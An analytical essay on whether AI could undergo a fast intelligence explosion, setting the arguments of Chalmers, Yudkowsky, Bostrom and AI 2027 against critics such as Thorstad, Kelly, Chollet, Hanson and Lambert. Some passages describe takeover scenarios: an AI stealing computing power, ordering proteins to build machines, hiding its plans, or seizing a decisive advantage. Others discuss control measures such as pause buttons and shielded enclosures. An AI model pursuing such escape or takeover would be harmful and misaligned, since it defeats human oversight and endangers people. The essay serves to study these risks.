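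Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is thin. He observes that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The objection seems right, since the example suggests that extra ability can produce an enormous gain once, while an explosion requires repeated gains.

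Someone could also accept every premise and still expect a gradual takeoff, although the argument has a reputation for implying a fast one. Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the last step.

Many people doubt that "intelligence" names a single measurable thing, but Chalmers shows that the argument doesn't depend on this. The argument requires only some ability that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability, and programming is an obvious candidate. Other abilities would grow too if they tend to accompany programming or if good programmers can build systems that have them. This is a separate question for each of scientific skill, political judgement and wisdom, and Chalmers leaves it open.

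### Reinvesting intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for a sudden takeoff in his debate with Hanson, treated the problem as one of investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asks what return an AI would get from using its intelligence to become more intelligent.

He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new neutrons. Because that number was above 1, the reaction sustained itself and doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

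Yudkowsky's reactor example shows the difference between how much further improvement each improvement leads to and how long that takes, which are easy to confuse. A takeoff is fast only if each improvement leads to enough further improvement and does so in a short time. The behavior of uranium proves nothing about software, and Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy.

He describes three possible outcomes, depending on how much further gain each gain produces. If each gain leads to a smaller one, the process dies out, and even millions of artificial geniuses accomplish little more than one. If each gain leads to a slightly larger one, AI gradually speeds up the whole world economy, which is roughly what Hanson expects. If each gain leads to a much larger one after a short delay, a single project may get far ahead of everyone else.

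Yudkowsky expects the high return, and his main evidence is human evolution. The fossil record gives no sign that each successive improvement in our ancestors' brains took ten times as long as the last. Evolution is also inefficient, because it works by random mutation and cannot plan. The early humans it produced did not help choose the next mutation, whereas an AI that works on AI would use its gains in intelligence to make further gains. Yudkowsky reasons that if a constant outside pressure could raise intelligence at a steady rate, a pressure that grows with intelligence should raise it at an accelerating rate.

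He adds that human minds leave plenty of room for improvement. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and we write software using brains that evolved for making bows and outwitting each other. It would be a strange coincidence if intelligence became much harder to improve just above our own level.

The evidence from evolution is suggestive, but the argument relies heavily on it. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can easily measure the returns in the fossil record, and that the difficulty evolution faced is almost certainly different from the difficulty engineers face. Genes for a better brain may have been easier to find than better learning algorithms are.

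A fast takeoff also requires the AI to find improvements without long waits. Yudkowsky therefore expects it to rewrite its software and rent or steal existing computers before it considers building a chip factory, because quick gains can compound. If an AI improves its ability by a tenth of a percent every hour and reinvests each gain, its ability grows more than six-thousandfold in a year. An investment that takes a year to multiply its ability by 100 would achieve far less. This calculation assumes that the AI can find thousands of such hourly gains.

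He is less definite about the timetable than his critics sometimes imply. The period between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence might last "months or years, or days or seconds". He also does not think the process must begin with Good's ultraintelligent machine. In 2013 he guessed that it could start with a system well short of a superfast John von Neumann, the mathematician he uses as a benchmark for genius.

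In Yudkowsky's scenario, a rapidly improving AI learns to predict the structures of proteins, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular machines. In 2020 AlphaFold, a specialised program from Google DeepMind, largely solved the prediction of protein structures, but no molecular factories followed. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because he had in mind a general intelligence that could exploit such a solution. However, the step from a scientific breakthrough to physical power was evidently longer than his scenario suggested.

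### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the same dispute its best-known formula. As Thorstad sets it out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

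Suppose an AI's intelligence stands at 100 points, human researchers supply 100 units of effort a month, and each additional point takes 10 units. The ratio of monthly effort to effort per point is 10, so the AI gains 10 points a month for as long as neither number changes.

Now suppose the AI takes over the research, and its monthly effort equals its own score. The pace of progress then depends on how recalcitrance changes as the AI improves. The table shows the monthly gain at four levels if the effort needed to gain a point stays at 10 units, halves each time the AI's score doubles, or doubles each time the score doubles.

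| AI's score | Effort per month | Gain if cost stays the same | Gain if cost halves | Gain if cost doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 200 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 | 10 |
| 800 | 800 | 80 | 640 | 10 |

If the cost stays constant, the AI keeps growing by 10 percent a month. If the cost falls, the AI reaches 200 points after five months, 400 after another two and a half, and 800 after little more than another month. If the cost doubles, an AI that does all its own research improves no faster than the human team did, so full automation of AI research does not by itself guarantee an explosion.

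Bostrom's own illustration resembles the falling-cost case. According to Thorstad, intelligence in this illustration first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by month 17.9, and becomes infinite under the formula at month 18. No real system could reach infinity, so the formula must break down before then, but it could break down at a level far above ours.

Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise because a promising project attracts money and people, and because at some stage the AI itself begins to supply much of the effort, a point he calls the crossover. He also expects recalcitrance to be low for a time, since a newly human-level AI might quickly become much more capable by moving to more computers or reading a vast library. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, he therefore thinks a takeoff lasting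 minutes to a few years is likely, although he does not exclude a slow one.

Some members of the group doubted that those easy gains would still be available. One asked why an AI that could read very quickly would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. This objection now looks good, because developers train language models on a large part of the public internet long before the models match people at everything. Another participant in *Superintelligence 6* noted that extra hardware and text are one-off gains anyway, which leaves the AI's own growing effort as the main reason to expect an explosion.

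Chalmers's proportionality, Yudkowsky's high returns and Bostrom's low recalcitrance are roughly the same premise, that as AI improves, its ability to make further improvements grows faster than the difficulty of making them. If this premise is false, there will be no intelligence explosion, even if the other premises are all true.

### Copies, speed and the last human step

Proponents also argue that copying would let machines put far more effort into research than people can. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a company with one capable AI researcher could run as many copies as its computers allow. Yudkowsky also expects the copies to work together better than people do. He cites a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of thousands of people who chose their moves together.

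Another argument for a fast takeoff is based on speed. Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours and get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In 1996 he combined this idea with the steady doubling of computer speeds. If AIs doing the research need two years of their own time to double the speed of the computers they run on, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and the endless series of doublings fits into four years. He has since abandoned that version because he expects better algorithms to matter much more than faster chips.

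Extra hardware could also make a takeoff fast. The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* observes that the fastest supercomputer of the time was about two hundred times as powerful as the system that ran AlphaGo. An artificial Einstein that made one great discovery every five years on AlphaGo's system would make one roughly every nine days on the supercomputer. The argument holds only if the AI starts on modest hardware. Yudkowsky admits that the first advanced AI might already use a large share of the available computing power, in which case nobody could easily speed it up. Since 2016 the leading laboratories have moved closer to that situation, as their models now require enormous data centres.

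One of these arguments is that automation could advance steadily for years with modest effects, then accelerate research sharply as AI takes over the last of the human work. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the work of research instantly, and people do the remaining tenth at their old pace. Research then goes only ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes at its share. If people do only a hundredth of the work, the limit rises to a hundred times, and if they do none, it disappears.

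Sceptics use the same arithmetic to argue that another slow step may remain once people are no longer involved. Yudkowsky answers that human thought is usually the slowest part of research. As evidence, he notes that most laboratories shut at night so that their staff can sleep, which makes sense only if equipment is less scarce than researchers' time. He contrasts them with astronomy and particle physics, where the instruments run day and night and faster thinkers would mostly spend longer waiting for their turn. Modern AI laboratories also keep their expensive chips busy around the clock, so by that test their research looks more like astronomy, which counts against his argument.

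### A narrow human band

Even at a steady rate of improvement, AI might pass through the human range very quickly if that range is narrow. The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates this with two invented scales. On the first, a chimpanzee scores 30, a dull human 60, an average human 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that gains two points a year takes seventy years to get from the dull human to Einstein, which leaves people plenty of time to prepare. On the second, the chimpanzee scores 60, the dull human 90, the average human 98 and Einstein 100. At the same two points a year, the AI gets from the dull human to Einstein in five years.

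The FAQ argues for the second scale on evolutionary grounds. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans, and the difference between an average person and Einstein required no further evolution. Progress in computer Go gives this scale some support. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional player in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

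According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. He takes this to suggest that a modest further step might bring abilities that nobody foresaw. Christiano replies that AI companies are trying to produce technology, whereas evolution was not selecting for it.

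These comparisons support the idea that an AI's abilities could change rapidly relative to people's, even without a feedback loop. But the time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce animals that could see and walk, and only a very short time to produce ones that could do algebra, yet computers mastered algebra long before robots could walk well.

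### AI 2027

Much of this reasoning reappears in *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It replaces Yudkowsky's lone self-rewriting program with a company whose AI systems do more and more of its research.

In the scenario, AI assistants help the leading laboratory improve its algorithms 50 percent faster in early 2026, so a year's progress takes eight months. By January 2027 the laboratory has a model that keeps learning after its staff start using it. The model is as good as the best human experts at the engineering side of research, but only as good as a mediocre scientist at choosing what to investigate. In March the laboratory has a system that surpasses all human programmers. By June it is running several hundred thousand copies, and most of its human researchers mainly manage the AI's work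 or struggle to keep up with it. In September an AI surpasses the human researchers too.

At that point, algorithms improve about fifty times as fast as they would with people alone, making nearly a year's progress every week. The speedup in the scenario is only fiftyfold, despite hundreds of thousands of fast researchers, because they have to share a limited supply of computing power for experiments. Even so, superintelligence arrives within months.

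AI 2027 describes everything after 2026 as much more speculative than what comes before, and some of its writers already expected events to take longer when it was published. In December 2025 the same group released a new forecasting model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than the earlier one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The new model kept the feedback loop but slowed its early part, in which AI still assists people. The later date is therefore only limited evidence against a fast takeoff, because progress can start later and still accelerate sharply.

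The scenario is useful because it lays out specific steps that others can check. Its precision can also mislead readers about how likely it is. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening on time, the chance that all ten do is about 11 percent.

### Outmatching people without omnipotence

None of these arguments requires the AI to be conscious. Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, sets it aside here. He measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and notes that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Bostrom's ratio has no term for experience, and the turning points in *AI 2027* depend on the AI's skill at programming and research.

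Proponents fear what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one project or system to take control of the world. An AI could provide that lead without being able to do everything. Yudkowsky remarks that once an AI is more powerful than the rest of the world economy, exactly how powerful it becomes hardly matters for present policy. What happens next depends mainly on what the AI prefers. The *Superintelligence FAQ* compares our position with that of lions. People cannot break the laws of physics, and an unarmed person alone among lions would soon be dead, but humanity decides whether lions survive.

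Humans dominate lions through weapons, organisations and thousands of years of accumulated knowledge, none of which a single clever person could produce at once. The FAQ answers that a superintelligence would have our civilisation to work with, and could persuade people or break into their computers. This helps explain how the AI might begin, but it is a separate premise from the one about self-improvement, and the argument depends on it nearly as much. In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the AI takes over only after people have deployed it widely and helped it build an economy of robots, which takes years.

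Proponents have sometimes used grander language. The FAQ quotes DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg describing superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power". Someone who read only that phrase could easily conclude that experts share the popular belief that such an AI would be all-powerful.

### The omnipotence test

A thought experiment for engineers can cause confusion even more easily. In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky asks the designer of an advanced AI to suppose that the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If the AI would then do something terrible, its design has a fault that the designer should correct, even if the AI will never have such power.

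The reasoning is ordinary engineering caution. Yudkowsky imagines NASA discovering that a rare alignment of four planets would crash its software and make a rocket's engines explode. The engineers would fix the program even if the next such alignment were a hundred years away, because a fault that appears in one strange case usually means that the program handles some more general case wrongly.

Applied to AI, the test rules out designs that are safe only because the AI is too weak or too ignorant to do harm. Suppose programmers plan to watch an AI and press a pause button if it becomes much more capable. This works only if the AI cannot improve faster than they can react. A design that passes the test would have the AI detect any new capability and pause itself until somebody approved it. The designers would then not need to know how fast an AI can improve, which experts disagree about.

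The test is not a prediction that an AI will become omnipotent. Yudkowsky also recommends backup measures, such as a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and he evaluates them assuming that the AI has realistic power and cannot violate the laws of physics. The enclosure would be useless against an omnipotent being, so the precaution makes sense only if one expects the AI to have limits.

Even sympathetic readers have disagreed about how extreme the imagined case should be. In a discussion on Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter asked whether an AI made of many parts must remain safe if only one part became omniscient. He thought this would be good to have but ambitious, and doubted that such large differences between parts would arise unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that the system should detect the imbalance and shut itself down safely. They disagreed partly about what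 is likely to happen, but the test does not depend on that.

In Yudkowsky's safety test, designers suppose that an AI has become all-powerful. Outsiders who read that instruction without the explanation might take it as a forecast, especially because Yudkowsky does forecast a sudden and possibly fatal takeoff. His forecast depends on high returns to self-improvement and on the AI's ability to turn intelligence into power. The safety test would be just as reasonable for a designer who rejected both assumptions.

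## The case against a fast takeoff

Critics of fast takeoff reject different parts of the case for it. Some deny that intelligence is the kind of thing that can grow explosively. Others accept that machines may far surpass people but doubt that they will do so quickly, or think that laws, factories and habits will determine how fast change comes, whatever happens in the laboratory. These objections are not all compatible. For example, Kevin Kelly holds that nobody can measure how intelligent a machine is, while Thorstad relies partly on measurements of how slowly machines have improved.

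### One quantity or many abilities

Kelly (2017), a technology writer who helped found the magazine *Wired*, points out in *The AI Cargo Cult* that zoologists have no way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is very bad at most of what people do well. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities. He expects machines to surpass us at some of them and lag at others, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

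Kelly also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind should do each job worse than a mind specialised for it. He therefore expected hundreds of new kinds of AI, none of them general-purpose. That forecast has failed. The leading systems of 2026 are general-purpose language models, and a single one can write software, prove theorems and steer a simulated robot.

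Kelly's point about animals holds, but Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blogger's reply to Kelly, adds that the danger doesn't depend on such a scale either. If a machine's skills let it change the world more effectively than we can, and its goals differ from ours, it hardly matters whether we call it smarter or merely different. The blogger also doubts that mental abilities trade off as sharply as Kelly supposes. If they did, people who are good at one mental task would tend to be worse at others, but they tend to be better.

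Kelly also argues that intelligence must have a limit, because all other known physical quantities, such as temperature and speed, are finite. He asks why humans couldn't already be at or near the maximum. The blogger agrees that there is a limit but gives reasons to think it is well above human intelligence. Human brains have to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and avoid overheating, and their nerve fibres carry signals slowly. Evolution also favoured people who reproduced and got on with their neighbours, which takes different skills from inventing technology. The blogger's argument is stronger, because we can't infer where a limit lies from the fact that it exists.

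Kelly is more convincing when he criticizes "thinkism", his term for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading existing papers and thinking hard, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than ours would still need a particle collider. Steven Pinker made a similar argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that people gain knowledge by testing explanations against the world, not by running an algorithm faster, and that even a machine that had read the whole internet would have only finite data.

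These arguments are strong against omniscience and instant cures, but weaker against rapid progress in AI itself, where experiments usually run on computers and don't have to wait for cells to grow. Kelly maintains that inventing new kinds of mind also takes trial and error. Many proponents of a fast takeoff agree, and *AI 2027* slows down its automated researchers for that reason. The remaining dispute is over how many experiments the available computers can run and how much researchers can learn from each. Neither Kelly nor Pinker tries to estimate these.

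Pinker also relied on how narrow AI was in 2018. He compared AI programs to savants that could barely handle any problem except the one they were designed for. That was fair at the time, but it doesn't fit today's language models.

### Brains and their surroundings

In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that only a small part of a person's ability comes from the brain, and the rest from a body, an upbringing and a civilisation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week on the sea floor, and children who grow up without human contact fail to acquire most human skills. Chollet also noted that most people with exceptionally high IQs do nothing exceptional, even in favourable surroundings.

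Chollet argued that no individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, although billions of people over many centuries have built up the science and tools that AI depends on. He expected improvements in machine intelligence to come from a whole civilisation too, not from a single machine rewriting itself. He added that science already uses its own results to make further discoveries, yet a vast increase in the number of researchers during the twentieth century seems only to have kept the pace of discovery steady.

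Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied the same year that we face only the problems of one orderly universe, where a method that works in one area often works in another. In his 2021 written debate with Christiano, he gave the example that evolution shaped human brains for chipping flint axes and outwitting rivals, yet those brains can also build nuclear power stations.

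The argument from culture is a stronger objection to the lone genius program of early scenarios than to present AI. Language models learn from much of what civilisation has written down, and a laboratory can run thousands of copies together. If invention requires a society, the copies might form one, though perhaps one less varied than ours.

### Innovation by many hands

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson also focused on society as a whole. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he expected AI to arrive much as industry did. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, different people made each advance, and nobody could name the day industrialisation happened. Hanson thought AI would likewise progress mostly through small improvements, which rival teams would buy, copy or build on, making it very hard for a single project to outgrow the rest of the world.

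Hanson's case against a fast takeoff still allows for rapid change. He has argued that an economy run by machines might double every month or so, whereas today's economy takes more than twenty years to double. He rejects the idea that a single machine in a basement would account for that growth.

Yudkowsky answers that nothing in industrial history resembles an AI that works on itself. Engineers who built better engines still had the same brains afterwards. In his debate with Christiano, he remarks that people can't read their own source code, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies.

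Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be simulations of individual human brains, which progress in machine learning has made unlikely. His prediction that progress would spread widely has held up better so far, since several companies have models of similar ability, often within months of one another. But a lead matters more when research is faster. With the fiftyfold speedup in the *AI 2027* scenario, a three-month lead would equal more than twelve years of research at the old pace.

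### Growth that has to last

Thorstad concedes more than Kelly or Chollet do. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that AI would then improve at a high and rising rate until it was hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as we are. Even if its intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and most proponents expect faster growth than that.

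Accelerating growth often does not last. World population growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known projection from 1960 had the population reaching infinity in 2026. In 2026 the population is a little over eight billion, and its growth is slowing.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because the industry put in far more labour and money as research became eighteen times less productive. Chips are also close to physical limits, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

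The chip figures show that the effort needed to keep doubling computing capacity every eighteen months had risen enormously, so improvement had been getting harder. This weakens Bostrom's illustration of an intelligence explosion. He supposed that the effort had stayed roughly constant, which would mean that machines get easier to improve as they get better.

Even so, the figures don't rule out an explosion. An eighteenfold rise over about 21 doublings means each doubling took some 14 percent more effort than the one before. If every doubling of an AI's ability also doubled the amount of research it could do, the added research would easily make up for the added difficulty. Discoveries can come faster even as ideas get harder to find, if the supply of researchers grows quickly enough. The measured returns to software research are more direct evidence on this than the figures for drugs or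 chips.

A lot therefore depends on another of Thorstad's objections, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had similarly told Kelly that each further level of AI ability takes an exponential improvement in computing.

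Whether growth looks linear depends on the scale, however. On the Elo scale used to rate chess and Go players, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years seems to improve linearly, but each version would easily beat the last. Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which AI improves exponentially. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, offered one the next year. It measured the length of software tasks by how long they took skilled people, and found that the length a model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't obviously twice as intelligent, so Thorstad can still dispute what the measure means.

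Two later papers reach similar conclusions about the singularity hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) argue that a weak version is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do within a short time, in ways that matter for safety.

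In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complains that people retreat to weaker versions of their claim when challenged. The complaint is fair against anyone who defends a modest speed-up and then assumes that one machine will rule the world. But some defenders weaken their conclusion too. A few months of very rapid progress could be dangerous even if it ended far short of a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person.

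### What friction takes away

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, accepts that AI is already improving AI. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he predicts that friction will keep the process from becoming explosive.

Some of the loss arises because AI can take over only narrow tasks. An agent can run many experiments to lower a model's test loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. But a model with a lower test loss isn't always more useful, and developers have to improve many qualities at once without making others worse. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance.

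Each additional AI agent also helps less than the last. A researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can direct thirty or forty, but Lambert doubts that many could think of three or four hundred worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. Computers are scarce too, and he expects managers to keep deciding who gets them no matter how good the models become.

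Kirk-Giannini defended copying in the online discussion of his paper. If a laboratory could duplicate its best engineer, Ava, he argued, every copy would be as good as the original, whereas ordinary recruits would get less able as it worked down the talent pool. A commenter replied that a company entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots and be "a literal groupthink factory". They may both be right at different scales. Ten Avas would probably outperform ten ordinary recruits, but nobody has experience with a hundred thousand copies.

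Several of Lambert's frictions exist only because people are still involved. An AI that chose research directions as well as the best scientists would not need a person to think up its tasks, and a company that saw it making rapid progress would have strong reason to give it more computers. So the disagreement is about whether AI can acquire a good researcher's judgement. Lambert thinks this won't happen soon, because there are too many things to try and too many qualities to aim for.

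*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a reason to expect general self-improvement to run into trouble. Self-improvement works when an external standard defines success, such as the rules of Go or a proof checker in mathematics. A system that improves itself across the board may also have to improve its own standard of success, and could then treat answers as right because they agree with its own judgments. AI research falls between these cases because developers can easily measure whether a change raises a model's test score, but it is much harder to tell whether the test measures anything valuable.

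Lambert wrote in March 2026 that AI progress would look more linear than exponential in retrospect. So far, the evidence from the rest of the year is against this prediction. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between early 2024 and late 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But doubling the rate of progress falls far short of an intelligence explosion, and Lambert did expect 2026 to feel like a huge step.

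The sceptics' argument that progress is not accelerating has held up less well. El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that loss was falling along a smooth trend with no sign of self-improvement. In November 2026, METR calculated from OpenAI's figures that loss had fallen about seven times as fast since the start of the year as in the previous four years. El Louadi also saw diminishing returns in the knowledge test MMLU, where annual gains shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose sharply. But MMLU scores cannot exceed 100, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

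### From the laboratory to the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the discovery of new AI methods from two later stages, the development of useful products and the slow process in which people and institutions change how they work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades as well, especially in places such as hospitals, where mistakes can cause serious harm.

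They also doubt that AI will surpass human ability. Human ability has always included the use of tools, so they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. This holds only as long as people improve on what the AI would do alone. A chess grandmaster who overrules a modern chess program usually makes its play worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's findings about slow adoption are compatible with a fast takeoff, because a laboratory can use its own models the day they are ready. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky uses slow adoption as a premise. He observes that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay is bureaucratic. He infers that AI will change the economy fairly little until some system is capable enough to bypass the bureaucrats. On that view, slow adoption would hide an approaching takeoff but not prevent it.

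In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone developed a much more general and capable kind, which they called strong AGI. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were developed and adopted in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon such a system is likely, which we can't determine from the history of electricity.

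### Christiano's smooth acceleration

Christiano only partly agrees with the critics. He expects AI to transform the world and, according to Astral Codex Ten, puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. He thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, which he defines as world output doubling over four years before it doubles over one year. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

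One argument against a fast takeoff is that engineers who can build something remarkable this year could usually have built a slightly worse version last year. A slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would still change the world a good deal. Ships, computers and chess programs all improved gradually.

Yudkowsky thinks this confuses technology with its effects. A forerunner may contain 95 percent of the technology and have far less than 10 percent of the impact. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency was handling a tenth as many transactions, and chimpanzees, whose brains closely resemble ours, do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of its plans would not act on them, while one that could hide them all might. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky forecasts that economic growth will stay near 5 percent a year until AI abruptly kills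 everyone.

Christiano replies that sudden jumps happen where few people are trying. He argues that AlphaGo jumped ahead because hardly anyone had invested in Go programs, and that human intelligence evolved without selection for technology. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that makes brilliant products for years before hiring a sales department. Its sales would then jump, but only because of an oversight that a profit-seeking company would not make. Christiano expects that if investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI, they will find the intermediate steps and leave few such jumps. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that so much money would come, but it did, and by late 2025 El Louadi was complaining about the trillions going into AI hardware.

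They disagree about self-improvement in much the same way. Christiano says AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but he thinks it might come only a month earlier, or an hour. His example is again the nuclear reactor, where a tiny change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Astral Codex Ten sides with Christiano, because Yudkowsky's view requires a long stretch in which better AI hardly helps researchers, followed by a sudden leap. Since 2022, AI has taken over research work a little at a time, beginning with programming, which also favours Christiano's view. But a process that begins gradually can still become very fast, so this is stronger evidence for a smooth takeoff than for a slow one.

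Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on, since both predict steady growth until the moment Yudkowsky expects disaster. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had thought this about twice as likely, somebody who had considered the two men equally credible should now favour him by about two to one. That is a modest shift, based on a single contest only loosely connected with takeoff.

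### Who assumes omnipotence

Kelly accuses his opponents of believing in an all-powerful machine without admitting it. He likens them to the Pacific islanders who, after the Second World War, prayed for aircraft to return with more cargo, and he calls the superhuman AI a god and a myth. Pinker similarly charges that they treat intelligence as a boundless power. The charge fits remarks such as Legg's about "absolute power", but the argument that AI is dangerous doesn't depend on such remarks. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog reply to Kelly, accepts that no machine could solve every problem. It argues that an AI might still overcome our defences if it could easily solve a fairly short list of problems that are impossible for us.

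Thorstad mainly disputes the predicted speed of growth, but he also asks why anyone should think a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than a person would have "godlike powers". He notes that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all the world's nuclear weapons would probably fail. Anyone who predicts that AI will destroy humanity therefore has to explain in detail how, and he finds the existing explanations inadequate.

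Chollet, Narayanan and Kapoor think ability depends on a whole society and its tools, so the idea of a machine that is all-powerful by itself makes little sense to them. Hanson, Lambert and Christiano mainly dispute that AI would become powerful suddenly or that its power would be concentrated in one place. Lambert still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years.

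## Whether self-awareness makes an AI more capable

Experts usually answer the fear of a self-aware machine by saying that self-awareness doesn't determine how dangerous it is. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, calls consciousness "irrelevant to AI risk". The institute observes that if a driverless car hits you, it makes no difference to you whether the car feels anything. A machine is dangerous if it is good at achieving goals that conflict with ours. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, likewise writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that competence matters rather than consciousness.

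This reply is sound, but it assumes the machine is already competent. People who hold the omnipotence assumption think consciousness is what makes the machine so competent, and the examples of the car and the missile have no bearing on that claim.

In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes the link between intelligence and consciousness. He argues that intelligence is mainly about doing and consciousness mainly about being, and that people bundle the two because both occur together in humans. He says we treat the human case as the definition, rank our own species above all others, and project human qualities onto anything that superficially resembles us. Many people suspect that chatbots are conscious, but Seth knows of nobody who suspects this of AlphaFold, which uses fairly similar technology to predict protein structures instead of words.

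The biases Seth describes explain why people would believe in a link even if there were none, but they don't rule one out. Two different things can still be connected. Good eyesight, for example, is different from marksmanship but helps with it. Seth also suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. If so, today's kind of computer will never be conscious, and AI has reached its current abilities without consciousness.

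### What a mental workspace does

The best argument for a link between self-awareness and capability comes from theories in which consciousness has a function. According to global workspace theory, the brain consists of many specialised systems that work in parallel without our awareness. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace, where all the other systems can use it. We can keep our balance without the workspace, but we need it to solve an unfamiliar problem in several steps, because we have to hold one result in mind while working on the next.

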